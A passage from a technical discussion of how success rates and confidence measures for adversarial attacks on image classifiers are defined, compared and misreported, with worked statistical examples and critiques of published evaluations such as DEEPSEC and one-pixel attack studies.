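The network that looks weakest in the universal-perturbation table depends on the size limit. VGG-16 is the easiest network to fool under the L2 limit but the second hardest under the L∞ limit. Saying that "VGG-16 has a fooling rate of 90 percent" would therefore be true but of little use without stating the limit.

Cinà and colleagues, in their 2025 analysis of inconsistent attack evaluations, point out that an attack may do well at one budget and badly at another. In this invented comparison, attack A wins at the smaller budgets and attack B at the largest:

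| L∞ budget, in steps out of 255 | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 10% |
| 4 | 55% | 50% |
| 8 | 70% | 95% |

Two papers could test these attacks honestly, one at a budget of 2 and the other at 8, and reach opposite conclusions. Real rates can rise just as steeply. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), the attack's targeted fooling rate climbs sharply between budgets of 2.5 and 10, then levels off at around 90 percent. Doubling the budget from 5 to 10 therefore raises the rate far more than doubling it again to 20.

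As a remedy, Cinà and colleagues describe a robustness curve, which plots accuracy under attack for every budget. A stronger attack makes the curve fall faster, leaving a smaller area under it. However, the curve starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy, so the area is a poor way to compare classifiers whose ordinary accuracies differ. Their own score avoids this by comparing attacks on one classifier at a time. For every budget, they take the lowest accuracy that any tested attack achieved, join these points into a lower curve, and measure the area between it and the curve of the attack being scored.

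An attack that searches for the smallest successful change gives the whole curve in one run. If $d_n$ is the size of the change it finds for image $n$, the success rate at budget $\epsilon$ is

$$S(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{1}[d_n \le \epsilon]$$

Suppose an attack needs changes of sizes 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 to fool a model on five images. At a budget of 4, the success rate is 60 percent. The median size is 3, the budget at which the success rate first passes one half. The success rate at a fixed budget and the median perturbation are therefore different points on the same curve of success rate against budget, and readers can calculate both if an evaluator publishes all the sizes.

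Fooling rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker is allowed. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, use the original fooling rate with an L∞ limit of 10. They train 40 perturbation generators, each aimed at a different internal feature of VGG-16, and try them in a fixed order on other networks. The first generator alone had an average fooling rate of 84.0 percent on 16 convolutional networks and 25.0 percent on seven transformers. When an image counted as a success if any of the first ten generators changed its label, the rates rose to 93.9 and 44.9 percent. With all 40, they were 96.2 and 53.5 percent. The ten-generator rate requires up to ten queries per image, so comparing it with another attack's single-attempt rate would be unfair. Cinà and colleagues make the same complaint about attacks that restart many times, and they give every attack a fixed number of passes through the network.

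### When some wrong labels are worse than others

Every changed label counts equally toward the fooling rate. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, object that confusing two breeds of dog may be harmless in practice, but failing to recognise a stop sign on a highway may not be. The problem is particularly clear on ImageNet, where about 12 percent of the classes are dogs and an attack could score well by making the model mistake one breed for another.

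They propose three other measures and apply them to 10,000 ImageNet images that were classified correctly before the attack. On such images, the fooling rate, the success rate among correct images and the error under attack are all equal. The first measure, FR@K, is the share of images whose original label falls out of the top $K$. Foolbox offers the same rule for single images. They compute FR@K for several values of $K$ up to 100 and summarise the results by the area under the curve. On GoogLeNet, the area was 0.83 for projected gradient descent, 0.40 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.02 for DeepFool. DeepFool almost always swapped the first and second labels and never pushed the original label below third place, as expected from an attack that stops just past the nearest boundary.

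The second measure counts a changed label only if the old and new classes differ enough in meaning. It uses Wu–Palmer similarity, which scores two words by their positions in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Mopuri and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7, and about 95 percent of ImageNet similarities fall below it. The third measure replaces similarity of meaning with visual similarity as the classifier itself has learned it. If $W_i$ is the list of weights that the last layer uses to score class $i$, the similarity of classes $i$ and $j$ is

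$$\text{Vis}(i,j) = \frac{W_i^{\top} W_j}{\lVert W_i \rVert\,\lVert W_j \rVert}$$

and a change counts if this is below 0.1.

Universal perturbations did more damage on the second measure than attacks tailored to each image, and DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack did the least. One likely reason is that a universal pattern pushes very different images towards the same few labels. GoogLeNet assigned 50,000 images with a universal perturbation to only 17 percent of the classes.

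Warnecke and Rieck found an even stronger concentration. Their attack passes each image through a small filter, like those that sharpen or blur photographs, and adds the result to the image. They trained a five-by-five-pixel filter against a ResNet-50. At the weaker of two strengths, which changes a typical pixel value by about eight steps out of 255, 39.1 percent of the successful attacks were classified as "window screen", and the next most common label accounted for 1.6 percent. At the greater strength, the most common label was "swing", with 20.1 percent. An even spread over ImageNet's classes would give each one 0.1 percent.

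Besides window screen, the common labels at the gentler strength included spider web, harp and shopping basket, all objects with fine lines or mesh. Perhaps the network is responding to texture that the filter adds, although Warnecke and Rieck say that the patterns behind the filters remain unexplained. The attack is nominally untargeted, but one label accounts for two successes in five, which a success rate alone would not show. That matters to someone defending a system in which a particular label is especially dangerous.

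The alternatives to the fooling rate also have problems. Mopuri and colleagues' measures don't always agree. Of the four networks they tested, ResNet-152 was damaged least when they measured similarity in meaning and most when they measured visual similarity. One of their DeepFool examples turns brain coral into jackfruit. The pair scores 0.46 for meaning, so the change counts as severe, but the two classes are unusually similar visually for that network, so by the visual measure the change doesn't count at all. Neither kind of similarity measures how dangerous a mistake is. Two traffic signs are close in meaning and may look alike, but mistaking one for the other could cause a crash.

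If an operator knows what each mistake costs, a more direct measure is the average cost,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n C\big(f(x_n), f(x'_n)\big)$$

where $C$ is zero when the label stays the same. Setting every other cost to 1 gives back the fooling rate. Without a particular use in mind, there is no obvious way to choose the costs, which is a fair reason to keep reporting the plain rate beside any weighted one. Mopuri and colleagues themselves accept that, for robustness as such, all changes of label should count equally.

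### How much a rate can vary by chance

Suppose an attack succeeds on 8 of 10 images. The observed rate is 80 percent, but another ten images from the same source could easily have given six successes or ten. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the result. The familiar version is the observed rate $\hat{p}$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 8 out of 10, this gives 55 to 105 percent, although a rate can't exceed 100 percent. For 10 out of 10, it gives an interval of zero width.

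The Wilson interval behaves better with few images. It includes every underlying rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed one. With $n$ images and $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Successes | Images | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 49% to 94% |
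| 10 | 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 80 | 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 | 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

So 8 out of 10 could come from an attack that works about half the time or from one that nearly always works. Using ten times as many images makes the interval roughly a third as wide. The number of images in the formula must match the rate's denominator. In the earlier example, the denominator for success among correct images is 800, so 600 successes give an interval of 72 to 78 percent. Even with a test of that size, chance matters about as much as the choice between the three definitions.

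Small samples are common when each test takes effort. Liu and colleagues' upload experiment used only 50 images for QQ, so the 20 percent survival rate of the ordinary Carlini–Wagner images has an uncertainty interval of 11 to 33 percent.

When two attacks use the same source images, comparing their results image by image is more informative than comparing separate intervals for their success rates. Only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds help determine which is stronger. Suppose attack A succeeds on 80 of 100 images and attack B on 70. If B succeeds only where A does, the results differ on ten images, and A succeeds on all ten. Two equally good attacks would produce a split that uneven about once in 500 tests. If instead A alone succeeds on 25 images and B alone on 15, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15 percent of the time. The two success rates are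 the same in both cases, so readers can distinguish the cases only if a paper publishes results for individual images.

### One patch tested on many images

The Wilson interval assumes that the trials are independent. Testing one adversarial patch on 1,000 unrelated photographs meets this assumption if the goal is to estimate how well that patch works on similar photographs, but not if the goal is to estimate how well the method for making patches works. All 1,000 results depend on the same patch, so if training happened to produce an unusually good one, the measured success rate will overstate how well the method usually works, even if more photographs are tested.

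Universal perturbations have the same problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled their training images five times and got five clearly different patterns for GoogLeNet, yet their main results give only one fooling rate for each network and size limit. With 50,000 validation images, the sampling error of each rate is under half a percentage point, but that error reflects only the choice of images, not how much the rate would vary between patterns.

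In a hypothetical test, an evaluator trains five patches and tries each on 1,000 photographs. The success rates are 88, 81, 76, 69 and 61 percent, with an average of 75. Treating the 5,000 results as independent gives an interval of about 74 to 76 percent. Treating each patch as one trial, with the usual small-sample correction, gives about 62 to 88 percent. The wider interval applies to the expected success rate of a sixth patch, meaning the average over training runs.

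Statisticians often describe this loss of information as a smaller effective sample. If each patch appears on $m$ photographs and there are $n$ results in all, then

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two results that share a patch. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1. Ten patches on 100 photographs each are worth about 92 independent trials. One patch on 1,000 photographs is worth about 10, so a success rate of 80 percent would be nearly as uncertain as 8 out of 10. A test with a single patch also gives no way to estimate $\rho$, so the evaluator can't even tell how serious the problem is.

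Images can also depend on each other. Consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical, as are Lemeire and colleagues' radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles. Their attack also uses one arrangement of reflectors for each vehicle class. Treating every image as an independent trial would make the 69.1 percent look more precise than it is. To estimate the uncertainty, an evaluator can resample whole videos, vehicles or patches instead of single images.

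Nakka and Alahi's transformer results suggest that repeated attempts on the same image are also dependent. If each of ten generators independently had a 25 percent chance of changing any image's label, at least one would succeed on 94 percent of images. The actual figure was 44.9 percent. The later generators may have been weaker than the first, but some images probably also resist nearly all of them.

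## Reporting the distribution of confidence

A success rate counts an image that reached the target class with 23 percent confidence the same as one that reached it with 97 percent. Evaluators who want to show the difference also report the confidences, usually as an average and sometimes as a histogram or a curve. These summaries can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders.

### Four summaries of the same ten attacks

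In the ten invented attacks used earlier to compare success rules, the target class ranked first on eight images, with confidences of 97, 88, 71, 56, 49, 41, 35 and 23 percent. On the other two images, another class ranked first, and the target class had confidences of 44 and 8 percent. The mean over all ten attempts is 51.2 percent, and the mean over the eight successes is 57.5 percent.

A histogram with bins 25 points wide sorts the ten attempts into groups of two, four, two and two, from lowest confidence to highest. It shows that the confidences are spread widely and don't cluster around 51 percent. But the failed image with 44 percent is in the same bin as three successes, so the evaluator has to mark failures separately. Readers can also only apply cut-offs that fall on the edges of the bins, such as 25, 50 or 75 percent, but not 40.

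The success-threshold curve has neither problem. For each threshold τ, it gives the share of attacked images on which the target ranks first with a confidence above τ. If $p_n$ is the target's confidence on attacked image $n$, then

$$S(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{1}[f(x'_n) = t_n \text{ and } p_n > \tau]$$

For the ten attacks, the curve passes through these points:

| Threshold | Successes above it | Height of the curve |
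|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10% |

At a threshold of zero, the curve gives the ordinary targeted success rate. A success with 71 percent confidence counts at every threshold from 0 up to 0.71, so it adds 0.71 divided by $N$ to the area under the curve. The area is therefore the success rate times the mean confidence of the successes, which here is 0.8 × 0.575 = 0.46. The mean confidence over all attempts is higher, at 0.512, because it also includes the target's confidence on the two failures.

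Suppose a second attack on the same ten images produces 95 percent confidence in the target class on five of them and fails on the other five, with 2 percent confidence in the target class on each.

| Summary | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all attempts | 51.2% | 48.5% |
| Mean over successes | 57.5% | 95.0% |
| Success rate with no cut-off | 80% | 50% |
| Success rate above 50% | 40% | 50% |
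| Success rate above 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Area under the curve | 0.460 | 0.475 |

The first attack's curve is higher at every threshold below 41 percent and lower from 49 percent until the second attack's curve drops to zero at 95 percent. A reader couldn't learn this from any single number in the table. Someone who only wants to know whether the classifier can be fooled would prefer the first attack, while someone facing a system that ignores uncertain answers would prefer the second.

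The curve, like any cut-off applied afterwards, depends on where the attack stopped. On a two-class problem, DeepFool's curve would stay level up to 50 percent and then drop sharply. If an attack stops early, the curve's height at a high threshold is only a lower bound on the success rate the attack would reach if it aimed for that threshold.

### Averaging over successes only

MindArmour, the security library in MindSpore, reports the "average confidence of adversarial class" (ACAC), which is the mean confidence in the wrong class over only the successful images. If there are no successes, MindArmour's code returns zero. DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform for comparing attacks and defences, uses the same measure.

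A better attack can have a lower ACAC, although the documentation treats a higher ACAC as the mark of a more successful attack. Suppose an improved version of the first attack raises the target from 44 to 49 percent on one of the failed images, just enough to rank first. The success rate rises from 80 to 90 percent, but ACAC falls from 57.5 to 56.6 because the new success is weak. Losing weak successes raises ACAC. If the first attack had failed on its four images below 50 percent, its ACAC would have been 78 percent. Applying a 50 percent cut-off before averaging also removes weak successes, so the resulting mean is always above 50 percent, however poor the attack.

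Two related measures in MindArmour also have the weakness of leaving out failed attacks. One is the average confidence left in the correct class. The other, called noise tolerance estimation, is the average gap in confidence between the top class and the runner-up, which is 40.9 points for the first attack. The library also computes a misclassification rate over all the inputs, and the documentation for a later release, MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.evaluations*, lists it beside ACAC. The rate makes ACAC much easier to interpret, since multiplying the two gives the area under the success-threshold curve.

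DEEPSEC's success rates had a similar selection problem. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) examined its results for two attacks that aim for the class the network considers least likely. The one-step version appeared to fool an adversarially trained network 39 percent of the time, compared with 16.3 percent for the multi-step version, which is normally much stronger. But DEEPSEC had tested the defence only with images that already fooled an undefended network, which were 134 of 1,000 for the one-step attack and all 1,000 for the multi-step attack. The one-step attack therefore fooled the defended network about 52 times, and the multi-step attack 163 times.

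There are other reasons not to rely on DEEPSEC's published averages. Carlini reimplemented the fast gradient sign method and fooled DEEPSEC's MNIST model 66 percent of the time, compared with the 30.4 percent DEEPSEC had reported. He also objects to DEEPSEC's overall robustness scores, which average over attacks with different limits on the perturbation. Such an average measures robustness against an attacker who picks a method at random, but a real attacker would pick the one that works. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) repeats several of these criticisms and evaluates defences with two robustness curves instead.

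### Patches scored by their average confidence

A distribution can also mislead if each value in it is already an average. Casper and colleagues plotted target confidences for adversarial patches covering a sixteenth of an image. They trained each patch to make a ResNet50 ImageNet classifier output one target class on any photograph, wherever the patch was placed. They also wanted the patches to look like something other than the target, so that people could learn from them which features confuse the network.

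Their full method used an image generator to draw the patch and added three terms to the training loss, which rewarded the patch for looking realistic, for looking like one particular class, and for not looking like the target. They compared seven methods: the full one, one without the generator, one without each of the three terms in turn, one with the generator alone, and one with neither the generator nor the terms. The last amounts to the original adversarial patch method from 2017, which adjusts the pixels directly.

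For each method, they picked target classes at random and made patches until 250 were successfully disguised, meaning that the network did not assign the target class when shown the patch alone. They then pasted each patch into 100 source images and recorded the network's average confidence in the target class. Each method's distribution therefore consists of 250 averages from 25,000 altered images.

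The 2017 method raised confidence in the target class the least. Results varied widely from patch to patch within every method, which Casper and colleagues attribute largely to the random choice of target. For comparison, they pasted in ordinary photographs of the target class, shrunk to the size of a patch, and got an average target confidence of 0.0024. Patches cut from the centres of such photographs gave 0.0018. An even split over ImageNet's thousand classes would give each class 0.001, so adding a small picture of the target had almost no effect.

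The researchers kept only patches that passed the disguise test, so the 250 patches are a selected group. The plot gives each method's disguise rate, which lets a reader estimate how many patches the method had to generate. A method with a rate of 50 percent would have needed about 500. Patches that look like their target may well be better at producing the target label. If so, discarding them would lower the confidences, and by more for methods that discard more patches. The test also relies on the network's classification rather than a person's judgement. Casper and colleagues point to a patch that the network classifies as a crane but whose colouring and pattern also resemble a pufferfish, its target.

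### What an average above 50 percent guarantees

Casper and colleagues treat the proportion of each distribution above 0.5 as a lower bound on the top-1 success rate. The guarantee described earlier for single images doesn't apply to averages like these.

Let $c$ be a patch's mean target confidence and $s$ the share of images on which the target exceeds 50 percent. Those images contribute at most 1 each to the mean, and all the others contribute at most one half. So

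$$c \le s + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s \ge 2c - 1$$

A mean confidence of 51 percent in the target class guarantees only that 2 percent of the images are above 50 percent. For example, suppose the classifier gives the target class 49.99 percent and the original class 50.01 percent on 98 of 100 images, and gives the target class nearly 100 percent on the other two. The mean rounds to 51 percent, but the patch has changed the label on only two images.

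The mean also sets an upper limit on $s$. Each image above 50 percent adds more than one half to the total confidence, so $s$ must be below $2c$.

| Mean target confidence | Lowest possible share above 50% | Highest possible share above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | just under 20% |
| 40% | 0% | just under 80% |
| 51% | 2% | 100% |
| 75% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 100% |

The share of the distribution above 0.5 can exceed the success rate even without a coincidence as unlikely as ninety-eight near-ties. Suppose every patch either works almost completely on an image or hardly at all, so that its mean confidence is about equal to its success rate. If half the patches have a mean of 60 percent and half a mean of 10 percent, half the distribution lies above 0.5, but the success rate over all the altered images is only about 35 percent. The supposed lower bound is then about 15 points too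 high. If every patch had a mean of 40 percent instead, the bound would be zero and the true rate about 40 percent.

The claim is true in one sense. If someone averaged the network's confidence in each label over the 100 images, a target averaging more than 50 percent would rank first. However, the network classifies one image at a time, so the averaged list doesn't correspond to any label it gives.

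A reader can get a valid lower bound from the plot by computing $2c-1$ for each patch, where $c$ is its mean confidence, replacing negative results with zero, and averaging. Four patches with means of 90, 80, 60 and 30 percent give bounds of 80, 60, 20 and 0 percent, which average 40 percent. Counting the patches with means above 50 percent would give 75 percent. A reader who had all 25,000 individual confidences could count the successes directly instead of using a bound.

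The same paper uses a much lower standard for patches that the researchers trained on a group of other networks and then tried on the ResNet50. It describes a sizable fraction of these as working with a mean confidence above 0.1. That is a hundred times what an even split across the classes would give, so the patches clearly had some effect, but a mean of 0.1 is possible even if the target class never ranked first.

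### Ten printed patches

To test whether the patches work outside the computer, Casper and colleagues made 100 more with their full method and printed the ten with the highest mean target confidence. They photographed each patch beside each of nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster, after checking that the network classified every object correctly without a patch. Over the 90 photographs, the network's confidence in the target class had a mean of 0.312 and a standard deviation of 0.318.

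The mean applies to the best tenth of the patches, which had already passed the disguise test, and a typical patch would probably do worse. Casper and colleagues say that printing reduced the patches' mean effectiveness by less than half. The selection may slightly exaggerate even that loss, because the highest of 100 scores tend to be partly due to luck and would fall somewhat on new images even without printing.

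They reported the spread as well as the mean, which lets a reader narrow down the number of photographs above 50 percent. For any confidence $x$ between 0 and 1, the quantity $2x^2 - x$ is at most 1, and it is at most 0 when $x$ is one half or less. Its average therefore can't exceed the share above 50 percent. Similarly, $3x - 2x^2$ is never negative and is at least 1 when $x$ is above one half, so its average can't be below that share. With mean $m$ and standard deviation $v$, the average of $x^2$ is $m^2 + v^2$, and

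$$2(m^2+v^2) - m \;\le\; s \;\le\; 3m - 2(m^2+v^2)$$

For the printed patches, this puts $s$ between 8.5 and 53.9 percent, so from 8 to 48 of the 90 photographs could have had a target confidence above one half. The mean alone would have allowed from 0 to 56, so the standard deviation narrows the range but still leaves it very wide. The number of top-1 successes could be higher than 48.

Casper and colleagues warn that the 90 results are not independent, since each patch appears in nine photographs and each object in ten. If results that share a patch had a correlation of 0.5, the 90 photographs would be worth about 18 independent ones by the formula for effective sample size given earlier, before allowing for the shared objects. A table of ten patches by nine objects would show whether a few patches succeeded with nearly every object or all ten succeeded occasionally.

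### One changed pixel in a cancer image

*One-Pixel Attack Deceives Automatic Detection of Breast Cancer* (Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues, 2020) reports a count above 50 percent and an average that can't both be right. The attack changes a single pixel in small microscope images of breast tissue. The classifier returns one score, its confidence that the image shows mitosis (cell division), which can be a sign of cancer. Its confidence in "normal" is one minus that score, so the label changes when the score crosses 0.5.

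The researchers attacked images in both directions, starting only from clear cases: mitosis images with scores of at least 0.9 and normal images with scores of at most 0.1. Their search tried 200 candidate pixels, then repeatedly combined and adjusted the best ones. Sometimes it stopped after the first 200 because they all gave nearly the same score. The researchers treated those attacks as failures and left them out of their success percentages.

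| | Mitosis to normal | Normal to mitosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images attacked | 5,343 | 80,725 |
| Searches that stopped at once | 1,594 | 80,520 |
| Attacks left in the analysis | 3,749 | 205 |
| Reported as crossing 0.5 | 3,407 | 173 |
| Reported as reaching 95% confidence in the wrong class | 895 | 0 |

Of the mitosis-to-normal attacks left in the analysis, 91 percent crossed the decision boundary, and 24 percent made the classifier at least 95 percent confident in the wrong answer. These are two points on a success-threshold curve, and they show how many successes a high cut-off would exclude. Dividing by all 5,343 images lowers the rates to about 64 and 17 percent, assuming that none of the abandoned searches succeeded. That assumption is roughly right, since those searches moved the score by only 0.06 on average and needed to move it by at least 0.4.

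In the other direction, the paper reports that 173 of the 205 attacks, or 84 percent, raised the score above 0.5, but it gives a mean final score of 0.36. Even if the other 32 images had scored zero, 173 scores above 0.5 would put the mean above 0.42. The count also conflicts with the typical rise in score. For at least half of the images, the score started no higher than 0.1 and rose by 0.27 or less, so it must have finished below 0.38.

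Perhaps the two groups were swapped, and 173 images stayed below 0.5 while 32 crossed it. That would agree with the reported averages, but the paper doesn't confirm it, so the 84 percent figure is best left unused. The statement that no attack passed 0.95 is more reliable, because the highest reported score is 0.86. The 205 attacks are what remained of 80,725 attempts, so the overall success rate would be about 0.2 percent with 173 successes and 0.04 percent with 32.

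A later study by the same group shows how informative a few percentiles can be. In *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen tried to make the changed pixel harder to notice by keeping its colour close to its neighbours'. The table gives the mitosis scores of 1,771 mitosis images before and after the attack.

| Mitosis score | Before | After |
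|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Median | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 20th percentile | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 10th percentile | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Lowest | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The attack barely affected most of the images and worked very well on a few, but a reader who saw only the means might think it made the classifier somewhat less sure about every image. The 10th percentile is 0.12 and the 20th is 0.67, so between 10 and 20 percent of the images crossed the boundary at 0.5. The mean of 0.78 alone would be compatible with any success rate from 0 to 44 percent.

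By contrast, the attacks on 2,849 normal images changed none of the labels. They raised the mean mitosis score more than fourfold, from 0.00048 to 0.0021, but the highest score after any attack was 0.43. A reader who saw only the relative increase in the mean could easily mistake this for a successful attack.

### What to publish

Most of these difficulties disappear if the evaluator publishes one row of data for every attempted image, including the failures.

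| Recorded for each attempt | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Correct label, and predicted label before the attack | Choose the denominator |
| Target class, and predicted class after the attack | Apply a targeted or an untargeted rule |
| Confidence and logit of the target and of its strongest rival | Apply any confidence cut-off or margin |
| Size of the perturbation | Check the budget and compare attacks at equal sizes |
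| Source image, patch and training run | Allow for results that depend on each other |

Publishing the logits of all the classes would also let readers recompute the confidences at a different softmax temperature. For 1,000 images and 1,000 classes, the million logits take up about four megabytes at 32-bit precision. An untargeted attack has no target class, so the evaluator can record the highest-scoring wrong class instead.

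The rows don't show what the researchers removed before making them, so a report should also give the number of patches or images they started with, how many they dropped at each step, and why. For the printed patches, it would give the number made before 100 passed the disguise test, then the ten chosen and the 90 photographs. For the cancer images, it would give 80,725 alongside 205.

Repeated runs also matter when the attack involves chance. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of the fast gradient sign method 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. DEEPSEC reported a single figure for each attack and no measure of variation, so many of the differences in its table could be due to chance. An evaluator can show this variation by plotting one success-threshold curve for each run.

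Each curve also applies to only one perturbation budget, and plotting curves for several budgets can expose mistakes. A larger budget should never make an attacker less successful, but Carlini noticed that DEEPSEC's MNIST attacks succeeded less often with an L∞ limit of 0.6 than with 0.2, a sign that something was wrong with the experiment.

If a paper has room for only a few numbers, the most useful ones are the number of attempts and the value of the curve at thresholds of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99. A reader who prefers a 50 percent cut-off can then use the value at 0.5, and one who cares only about the predicted label can use the value at 0.

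## What is lost when low-confidence successes are discarded

An evaluator can use a minimum confidence as a stopping rule or as a filter. With a stopping rule, the attack keeps changing the image until the model's confidence in the target class reaches the cut-off, and the main drawback is a larger perturbation. A filter is applied after the attack has finished under a looser rule, and it drops every image below the cut-off. It doesn't alter the images, but it can discard a large share of those on which the attack worked.

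### Continuing until the target is confident enough

Labib and colleagues built a stopping rule into their version of DeepFool, which they call Enhanced Targeted DeepFool. The user picks a target class $t$ and a minimum confidence. At each step, the attack computes the gap $g$ between the logits of the target and the original class $o$, and the direction $w$ in which that gap grows fastest:

$$g = f_t(x) - f_o(x), \qquad w = \nabla f_t(x) - \nabla f_o(x), \qquad r = \frac{|g|}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\,w$$

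The algorithm adds $r$ to the image and runs the classifier again. The loop ends when the target is the predicted class and has at least the minimum confidence, or after 100 steps. The formulas use only the original and target classes, so the loop may have to continue after the target has overtaken the original because a third class ranks first. This version needs only two gradients per step, whereas ordinary DeepFool needs one for every class.

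The step size explains why extra confidence takes several more steps. On a classifier with linear logits, the first step closes the gap between the target and the original class, and DeepFool's 2 percent overshoot puts the target slightly ahead. Each later step roughly doubles that lead. If the original class began 5 logits ahead, the target would lead by 0.1 after the first step, then by about 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.7 and 3.4. With two classes, 90 percent confidence takes a lead of 2.2, so the attack would stop at 3.4, with a confidence of about 97 percent, having changed the image more than the cut-off required.

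Labib and colleagues ran the attack on ImageNet with random targets and four settings of the minimum. They measured the perturbation as an L2 distance, given as a percentage of the largest possible distance.

| Minimum confidence | Success rate | Average perturbation | Average confidence in the target | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1.44% | 35% | 23 |
| 50% | 99% | 1.55% | 66% | 24 |
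| 70% | 99% | 1.73% | 81% | 26 |
| 90% | 98% | 2.03% | 94% | 29 |

Requiring 50 percent confidence increased the average perturbation by about 8 percent, and requiring 90 percent increased it by 41 percent. The success rate barely moved. The cost was different on three smaller datasets:

| Dataset | Average confidence with no minimum | Extra perturbation at 50% | Extra perturbation at 90% | Success rate, no minimum and 90% |
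|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 35% | 8% | 41% | 99%, 98% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 53% | 0% | 25% | 99%, 97% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 53% | 12% | 50% | 98%, 98% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 65% | 2% | 24% | 100%, 100% |

The published skin-lesion perturbations are rounded to 0.008 and 0.010 percent, so the 25 percent increase could be anything from 12 to 40 percent.

Labib and colleagues call the extra perturbation negligible, which is reasonable if the concern is whether people would notice it, since their measure of visual similarity on ImageNet stayed at 0.99 out of 1 in every row. But an extra 41 percent could easily change the order when attacks are compared by perturbation size. It could also change which attacks succeed under a fixed limit. If the limit were 1.5 percent, an image that needed the average change would pass with no confidence minimum but fail with a 50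 percent minimum.

Labib and colleagues define success as reaching the target class and do not mention the minimum confidence, so an image that ran out of steps with the target ranked first at 80 percent might count as a success in the 90 percent row. The average confidence of 94 percent suggests that most images reached the minimum, but it doesn't prove that 98 percent did.

A high confidence minimum is also harder to reach on some networks than on others. The main experiment required 95 percent confidence, and attacks still succeeded 97 percent of the time on four of the six ImageNet networks. The rate was 89 percent on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. Attacks on it took an average of 67 steps and an average perturbation of 11.27 percent, so some may have failed only because they reached the limit of 100 steps.

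A stopping rule that requires a minimum confidence can make an attack look slightly worse in a table of success rates. On MNIST, Labib and colleagues report a success rate of 96 percent for their attack and 97 percent for an earlier method, Targeted DeepFool. Targeted DeepFool stops when it reaches the target class, with no minimum confidence, so its stopping condition is easier to meet.

An evaluator can test several confidence minimums in a single run. In Enhanced Targeted DeepFool, the minimum only decides when the loop ends, so a run with a 90 percent minimum passes through the same image at which a run with no minimum would have stopped. Saving the perturbation when the target class first ranks highest, and again when its confidence passes 50, 70 and 90 percent, would give all four rows of the ImageNet table from the 90 percent run alone.

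### Dropping finished images

Suppose an evaluator instead ran the attack with no minimum and then dropped every image below 50 percent. The average confidence of 35 percent is enough to show that many images would go. The limit given earlier for patches, that the share above 50 percent is less than twice the mean, comes from Markov's inequality. For a mean confidence $\bar{p}$ and any cut-off $c$,

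$$\text{share of images with confidence of at least } c \;\le\; \frac{\bar{p}}{c}$$

The filter would keep at most 0.35 / 0.5, or 70 percent, of the images, so it would drop at least 30 percent. The same 50 percent requirement gives a success rate of 99 percent when used as a stopping rule, but at most about 70 percent when used as a filter.

The true loss is probably much greater. To reach the limit, 70 percent of the images would need a confidence of exactly 50 percent and the rest would need a confidence near zero. If the images above the cut-off averaged 60 percent and those below it averaged 25 percent, only 29 percent of the images would pass the cut-off.

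The run with a 50 percent minimum offers a second check, provided that it used the same images and targets. Any image that had already reached 50 percent confidence in the other run would have stopped at the same point in both, so the whole rise in the mean, from 35 to 66 percent, must come from images that had stopped below 50. No image can gain more than 100 points, so at least 31 percent of the images had stopped below 50. If those images gained 40 points on average, they made up 78 percent of the total.

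A cut-off of 50 percent can discard many successes even when the mean confidence is above 50 percent. On EuroSAT, the mean was 53 percent without a minimum and 60 percent with a minimum of 50 percent, so by the same reasoning at least 7 percent of the images began below the cut-off. The lower bound given earlier for patches, twice the mean minus one, shows only that at least 6 percent were above it, so the filter could have dropped anywhere from 7 to 94 percent of the images.

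### The original one-pixel attack

The one-pixel attack that Korpihalkola and colleagues used on cancer images comes from a method that Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) introduced for ordinary photographs in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. The attack needs only the classifier's confidences. Each candidate specifies a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each round it creates 400 more by combining existing ones, and a new candidate replaces its predecessor if it scores better. The search runs for at most 100 rounds.

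Su and colleagues tested the attack on two versions of CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. The Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 includes blurred, rotated or otherwise altered images. An image counts as a success if any wrong label ranks first. The last column averages over successes only.

| Images | Network | Success rate | Average confidence of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | AllConv | 68.71% | 79.40% |
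| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 72.85% | 75.02% |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 63.53% | 65.25% |
| Original CIFAR-10 | AllConv | 22.60% | 56.57% |
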